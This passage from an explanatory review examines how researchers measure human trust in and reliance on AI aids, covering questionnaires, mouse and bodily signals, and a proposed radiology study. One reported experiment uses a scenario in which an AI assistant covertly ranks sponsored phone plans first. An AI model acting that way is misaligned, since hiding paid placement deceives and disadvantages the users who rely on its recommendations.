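Suppose a third doctor scores 1.0 on both ratios. She may be excellent at judging when to trust the aid. Or she may distrust it and check every disputed region against the patient's earlier scans, which happen to settle the matter each time. In that case, she would do just as well with suggestions from a stranger. Her perfect score shows that she handles disagreements well, but not what she expects of the aid.

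A fourth doctor knows that the aid is right in 85 per cent of cases and that she is right in 80 per cent, and her trust matches these figures. When they disagree, she can't tell which of them is wrong, so her best policy is to follow the aid every time. This gives her a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, the same scores as someone who copies the aid without thinking. Well-calibrated trust can't make her keep her own answer in the right cases if nothing in those cases indicates that the aid is wrong.

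People's expectations of an aid can also become more accurate without any visible change in how they use its advice. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. A researcher who measured only that willingness would probably have concluded that the information was useless.

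Self-reported reliance bears some relation to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system also followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was .43, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less. This fits the idea that checking can replace reliance, but people may also have checked more because they expected less of the system.

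### What trust questionnaires ask

Jian, Bisantz and Drury's twelve-statement checklist is the most widely used questionnaire about trust in automation. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* tested the checklist on AI and derived a three-statement version, which covers whether respondents are confident in the AI assistant, whether it is reliable and whether they can trust it. Many researchers instead write their own questions or ask for a single rating.

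| | Twelve-statement checklist | Three-statement version | Single trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | Yes ("dependable", "reliable") | Yes ("reliable") | Left to the respondent |
| Honesty or intentions | Yes ("has integrity", "deceptive") | Not directly | Left to the respondent |
| Distrust | Five statements | None | None |
| What the respondent could lose | No | No | No |

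None of the three measures includes an item about vulnerability. The checklist includes a statement that the system's action will have a harmful outcome, but a student could agree with this about a medical aid that will never affect her. Researchers therefore have to design studies in which participants are vulnerable, and Vereschak and colleagues found that they often don't.

Another statement in the checklist, "I am familiar with the system", seems out of place, because a radiologist may know an aid very well and think it useless. In the first two studies in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, answers to this statement correlated only .33 to .39 with the rest of the scale, compared with .84 to .91 for "I can trust the system".

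These studies tested the scale with short written scenarios. In one, an AI assistant had previously recommended a phone plan. Some participants read that the plan had poor reception and too little data, while others read that it suited them well. In another version, the assistant had either put sponsored plans first without saying so or ranked all the plans by quality. People reported more trust in the better assistant on both the full and the short scale, whether the assistants differed in performance or in honesty.

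The short scale thus registered dishonesty even though none of its statements mentions it. The scale can help detect a change in trust but not explain it. If a hospital saw its radiologists' scores fall, it couldn't tell from the scores alone whether they had noticed more errors or had learned that the supplier was hiding bad results.

Scores on both scales also predicted whether people said they would follow the AI's recommendation. In the first two studies, statistical models that included the trust score explained at least 70 per cent of the variation in these intentions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, self-reported reliance explained only 18 per cent of the variation in actual behaviour. The studies used different questions and tasks, but a large gap is unsurprising because "I can trust the AI assistant" and "I would follow the system's recommendation"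 are similar statements, and participants rated both within minutes of reading the same story. The researchers had also chosen the three short-scale statements partly because they correlated with intentions. They acknowledge that the scale still needs testing against behaviour.

The short scale's Cronbach's alpha was .97, high enough to suggest that its three statements are nearly the same question, so the scale may add little to a single rating. A single rating is quicker still, and researchers can ask for it after every case, but each respondent has to decide what "trust" means, so one radiologist may rate the aid's accuracy and another the company's honesty.

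Scales made up entirely of favourable statements are also more sensitive to people's answering habits. If someone tends to rate every statement one point higher than other people do, her trust score on the short scale rises by one point. On the checklist, researchers reverse the five distrust answers before averaging, so seven answers rise and five fall, and her score rises by only 2/12, or about 0.17 points. However, the short scale didn't give generally higher scores in the phone plan studies. The assistant with the bad record averaged 2.66 on the short scale and 3.45 on the full checklist, while the assistant with the good record averaged 5.22 and 5.05. People also sometimes misread reverse-scored statements.

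Researchers often adapt existing statements without testing whether the new version still measures the same thing. *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* (2025) says that no scale of trust in AI is universally accepted, and combines statements from several sources. One is about whether "this AI system" was designed to help users, while others are about whether "smart (AI) technology" in general is honest, competent or cares about people's well-being. A radiologist could think well of her own aid and badly of the industry, which would put her total score somewhere in between. Replacing "the system" with "the AI assistant" is probably harmless if both refer to the same thing, but replacing it with "AI" may produce a different question.

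### Mouse movements and bodily signals

Questionnaires interrupt people's work, so some researchers have looked for signs of trust in heart rate, skin conductance, brain activity, eye movements and mouse movements. In Dechant and colleagues' experiment with offensive tweets, a statistical model included ratings of trust and self-confidence, along with age, gender and the AI's accuracy. It explained about 3 per cent of the variation in decision time and 8 per cent of the variation in average mouse speed, the best result they reported for time and speed.

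Self-confidence was more strongly related to both measures than trust was. So if a radiologist moved her mouse quickly towards "tumour", it is more likely that she was sure of her own reading than that she trusted the aid. Bodily signals may have a similar problem. Dechant and colleagues point out that trust is an attitude and may have no distinct physical effect, whereas anxiety can make the heart beat faster. A racing heart could mean that the radiologist doubts the aid, or that she has found a large tumour. Eye movements are probably more useful for measuring checking than trust.

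### A study of the radiologist's case

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured trust and behaviour separately in a study of people who checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. They recorded how long participants took, how many answers they accepted and how many they judged correctly, and asked them about their trust. About 30 per cent of the answers were deliberately wrong. Participants could consult the full article, three relevant passages from it, or a language model's explanation of the answer. Explanations saved time but led people to accept more answers and miss more errors. People were also faster with the three passages than with the full article, and about as accurate.

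Because the researchers knew which answers were wrong, they could tell that the extra acceptance did harm. But they didn't record what participants would have answered without the AI, and the acceptance rate doesn't show how thoroughly people checked.

A study of radiologists using an automated aid to read lung scans could add both. The researchers would use old scans for which biopsies or later scans have shown whether the patient had a tumour, because it would be wrong to plant errors in the care of real patients. Mistakes on old scans wouldn't harm anyone, so participants would need another reason to avoid them. They could receive a substantial payment that shrinks with every missed tumour and every needless test, and agree to let a senior colleague see their results.

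Each radiologist would read 400 scans over several days, in blocks of 25 and in random order. She would read 100 without the aid as a baseline. For 200, she would record her own reading before seeing the aid's, so that the researchers could calculate the two ratios. For the last 100, the aid's circles would be visible from the start, as they are in her hospital. If she were right on 80 per cent of scans and the aid on 85, and their errors were independent, then among the 200 scans there would be about 34 where only the aid was right and 24 where only her first reading was right. This is enough to distinguish a doctor like A from one like B, but not to detect a small difference.

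| Construct | Measure |
|---|---|
| Trust | How willing she is to depend on the aid for the next block of scans, and how many of its readings she expects to be right |
| Distrust | Whether she expects the aid to mislead her, with equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements |
| Self-confidence | How many scans in the next block she expects to read correctly without help |
| Checking | Which regions she enlarges and which earlier scans she opens before she decides |
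| Reliance | The two ratios, with separate figures for circled and unmarked scans |

One group of participants would answer the questions before the first block and after each later one, because trust may take time to develop. Repeated questions might make people think about the aid more than they otherwise would, so a second group should answer them only at the beginning and end.

The combination of results would be more informative than any single measure.

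| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| She expects too much of the aid, checks little and follows its errors | Overtrust has made her complacent |
| She expects the aid to mislead her but checks little and follows its errors | Time pressure, tiredness or fear of blame, rather than trust |
| She expects the right amount, checks thoroughly and still follows its errors | The circles influence how she reads ambiguous shadows, or the scans don't show that the aid is wrong |
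| She expects the right amount of the aid, overrates herself and rejects its correct advice | Excessive self-confidence, rather than distrust |
| She expects too little of the aid and rejects its correct advice | Undertrust, together with distrust if she also expects it to mislead her |
| She trusts the aid, checks thoroughly and scores high on both ratios | Her trust hasn't replaced her own judgement |

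These explanations would still need testing, because each pattern could have another cause. The researchers could show the aid's true error rates to half the radiologists with the first pattern. If that half then expected less of the aid and followed fewer of its errors, without rejecting more of its correct advice, overtrust was probably part of the problem. The researchers could also give half the radiologists with the second pattern twice as long for each scan. If that half checked more and followed fewer of the aid's errors while their opinion of it stayed the same, a hospital with the same problem would do better to change its schedule than to try to change its staff's opinion of the aid.
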